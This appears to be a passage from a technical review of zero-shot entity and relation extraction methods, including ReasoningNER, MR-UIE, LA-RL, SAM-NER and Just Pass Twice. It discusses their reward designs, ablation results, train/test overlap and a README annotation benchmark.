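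A round of reinforcement learning followed, in which the model wrote several answers to each prompt. The reward for an answer was ten times its F1, plus 1 if it had the right format and used only types from the schema. Training made an answer more likely if its reward was above the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Here *R<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of answer *i*, *G* is the number of answers, and training makes answer *i* more likely when *A<sub>i</sub>* is positive. If four valid answers have F1 scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, their rewards are 9, 7, 7 and 5. Training favours the first answer, discourages the last, and neither favours nor discourages the other two.

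ReasoningNER averaged 56.8 over 20 datasets, compared with 47.8 for GLiNER and 45.7 for UniversalNER. The paper partly credits reinforcement learning for this result, but the score comes from a version that hadn't gone through it. An ablation on the 1.7-billion-parameter version gives a clearer picture of what helped:

| Training | Average F1 on the seven datasets |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9 |
| Pile-NER with its original annotations | 40.3 |
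| DeepSeek-R1's annotations, without the reasoning | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1's annotations, with the reasoning | 63.0 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 65.1 |

The new annotations added 20.3 points, while learning to write the reasoning added only 2.4. Reasoning may still have contributed indirectly, since DeepSeek-R1 reasoned before it annotated. The new annotations may also have helped less than the 20.3-point gain suggests, because UniversalNER reached 53.4 with the original annotations, although it used a larger model and carefully chosen questions about entity types absent from the text.

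ReasoningNER's training data overlaps with its tests. It reuses Pile-NER's passages and schemas, and Pile-NER contains nearly every type name in the seven-dataset test. The reinforcement learning also used 4,703 examples from InstructUIE's 20 supervised datasets, which include MIT Movie and MIT Restaurant. The final model's 72.4 average is therefore not a fully held-out score.

The MIT examples don't seem to have raised the zero-shot score, though. Reinforcement learning changed the score on MIT Movie from 76.0 to 76.3 and on MIT Restaurant from 57.6 to 56.8, while the CrossNER average rose by about three points. Full training on a dataset still helps the model far more. A version trained on all 20 datasets averaged 85.2, 28 points above the zero-shot score.

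MR-UIE trains on several lines of reasoning for each example. Li and colleagues took examples from 11 datasets in IEPile and had DeepSeek-R1 propose 15 strategies for each, based on ways of thinking, professional roles and rules of thumb. They kept five strategies, had DeepSeek-R1 apply each one, and discarded attempts that gave a wrong answer. If at least three attempts succeeded, the example became training data for reasoning. Harder examples were used for reinforcement learning, where the model could choose its own strategy.

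MR-UIE's zero-shot results are mixed. It beat a model trained on the full IEPile data on CrossNER (62.2 against 56.5) and on Chinese financial events (83.8 against 70.1 for triggers). It did worse on Chinese relations (23.3 against 28.6) and on events in oil news (21.2 against 33.9 for triggers). Any of these gaps is hard to attribute to reasoning, because the two models were trained on different data and MR-UIE's training and test schemas overlap.

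MR-UIE's ablation uses only datasets from the training mixture, so it doesn't settle whether general-purpose models need extraction training to handle a new schema. On those datasets, removing the reasoning examples lowered F1 by 1.6 to 2.5 points, and removing reinforcement learning lowered it by 1.1 to 3.4. In another experiment on datasets seen in training, the model scored lower with a randomly chosen strategy than with no reasoning.

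LA-RL, a method by You and colleagues, aims to teach a model to correct its own mistakes. The model extracts entities and relations, names the errors it has made (such as a missing relation or reversed arguments) and writes a revised answer. To create training examples, they ran Qwen2.5-7B on SciER's training data and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the output with the correct answers and label the errors. Two rounds of reinforcement learning followed. The first rewarded only the revised answer, while the second also rewarded a good first attempt.

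On the unfamiliar papers, LA-RL scored 56.7 on relations, 19.9 points above a version without reinforcement learning. This test uses the same three entity types and nine relations as the training data, so although the paper calls it out-of-distribution, it measures transfer to new texts, not to a new schema.

The error labels contributed little to the gain. A version that revised its answer without naming the errors scored 56.2. You et al. didn't test the same amount of reinforcement learning without revision, so it's unclear how much the revision itself helped.

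The benefit of training on one schema almost disappeared with new relation schemas. LA-RL scored 35.5 on CoNLL04 and 13.5 on NYT10, compared with 33.8 and 11.6 for Qwen2.5-7B without extraction training.

### Changing how the model reads the schema

Some methods try to make an unfamiliar type easier to interpret instead of training the model to reason about it. *SAM-NER* inserts a step between finding an entity and giving it a type from the new schema. Two extractors, one trained on IEPile and the other on Pile-NER, first propose entities. A classifier then assigns each entity to one of 14 broad categories, such as "person" or "medicine". Finally, a general-purpose model uses the definitions of the category and the target types to pick the target type that fits best.

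Replacing the last two steps with a classifier that predicts target types directly lowered the CrossNER average from 66.3 to 56.2. This ablation removes the broad categories, the definitions and the final model all at once, so we can't tell which of them matters. The loss was smallest in politics, at 4.5 points. The broad categories may be less useful there because knowing that someone is a person doesn't help a model choose between "person" and "politician".

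The extractor trained on Pile-NER often returned generic words such as "data" or "user", so *SAM-NER* discards its one-word answers unless the other extractor also found them. This simple filter raised the CrossNER average by about four points.

Language models normally read from left to right, so the vector for each word contains information only from that word and the words before it. In "Jordan signed the treaty", the vector for "Jordan" can't include the later words that identify it as a country. *Just Pass Twice* puts the text in the prompt twice and takes the vectors from the second copy, where each word's vector can include information from the whole sentence in the first copy.

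The tagger then compares each word with each type:

$$s_{ij} = \mathbf{t}_i^{\top} W \mathbf{p}_j + b_j$$

In this formula, **t**<sub>*i*</sub> is the vector for word *i*, **p**<sub>*j*</sub> is the vector for the definition of type *j*, and *W* and *b<sub>j</sub>* are learned. The word gets the type with the highest score, or no type if the "not an entity" option scores highest. Neighbouring words with the same type form one entity. The tagger therefore can't return one entity inside another or separate two adjacent entities of the same type.

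For the 4-billion-parameter version, the average on the seven datasets fell from 70.9 to 55.7 when the text appeared only once, and to 58.3 without definitions. Putting the definitions only in the prompt gave 63.3, and using them only as vectors gave 65.2, so the tagger does better when it uses them both ways.

The training data consists of 17,489 Wikipedia passages in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked entities of 5,009 types. *Just Pass Twice* states that this data doesn't overlap with any test dataset. But CrossNER is also Wikipedia text, and some of its types are probably among the 5,009.

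The tagger's results are further evidence that written reasoning isn't essential. On the same 20 datasets where ReasoningNER averaged 56.8, the tagger averaged 55.5 with 4 billion parameters, half as many as ReasoningNER, and no reasoning text, though it did receive definitions. Tagging CrossNER politics took it 90 seconds and cost an estimated $0.13, compared with 580 seconds and $0.49 for GPT-5.

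### Small models trained on the target relations

In June 2026, *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* reported that a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model beat two frontier models at relation extraction. On general-domain datasets, the small model's average score was 0.83. GPT-5.4 reached 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.66, each with a minimal prompt and no examples.

This comparison doesn't measure which approach transfers better, because the small model had trained on labelled data from the test domains, while the frontier models had only a prompt. A RoBERTa classifier trained on such data also beat both frontier models, although it can't accept a new relation. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* attributes the small models' lead to training on the task and makes no claim about transfer to other domains.

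The results on literary text also show how much the source of the labels matters. On a human-annotated dataset of biographies, tuned small models scored 0.92 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.83. The gap was much larger on a fiction dataset that GPT-4o had annotated, where GPT-5.4's score works out to about 0.33. The small models had learned GPT-4o's labelling patterns from the training data, but GPT-5.4 had no examples of them.

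To test transfer fairly, researchers would have to train the small model on some relations and compare it with a prompted frontier model on others. The results on CrossRE come close to such a comparison. CALON averaged 36.0 on CrossRE when it had to find the entities itself, while SMADE-IE scored 12.3 on a sample of 200 sentences. But SMADE-IE used GPT-3.5 for this test, so a customer can infer little about newer models from the result.

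### New annotations for README files

*NERdME* (2026) has new annotations for 200 README files, the introductory documents in code repositories. Three annotators marked spans of ten types in each file, and the dataset keeps only those that at least two of them agreed on. The files were already public, so a model may have been trained on the texts but not on these annotations.

The table gives exact-match F1 for each type. The prompted column shows the best result from a group of older models that includes GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The other column shows the best result from small classifiers trained on the dataset.

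| Type | Prompted | Trained on NERdME |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 86.2 | 78.4 |
| Publication | 65.0 | 82.1 |
| Project | 53.7 | 34.2 |
| Conference | 47.6 | 58.4 |
| Dataset | 45.3 | 63.9 |
| Evaluation metric | 33.9 | 44.8 |
| Programming language | 31.7 | 80.0 |
| Software | 23.1 | 72.5 |
| Workshop | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| Ontology | 18.5 | 73.1 |

The trained classifiers lead on seven of the ten types, by up to 55 points. Some of the largest gaps are on types with familiar names, such as "software" and "programming language". A README file can mention Python in a sentence, a command or a web address. Even a model that recognizes the name, as GPT-4o-mini surely does, can't tell from the name alone which mentions to label or where they end. *NERdME* gives an example in which annotators disagree on whether Python is software or a programming language. Newer models may do better, especially if the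 prompt includes the annotation guidelines.

Prompting did better than the trained classifiers on licences, projects and workshops. The dataset has only 79 mentions of workshops, and the trained classifiers got none of the test mentions exactly right. Training doesn't always need many examples, though. The best trained classifier scored 73.1 on ontologies, which have only 112 mentions.
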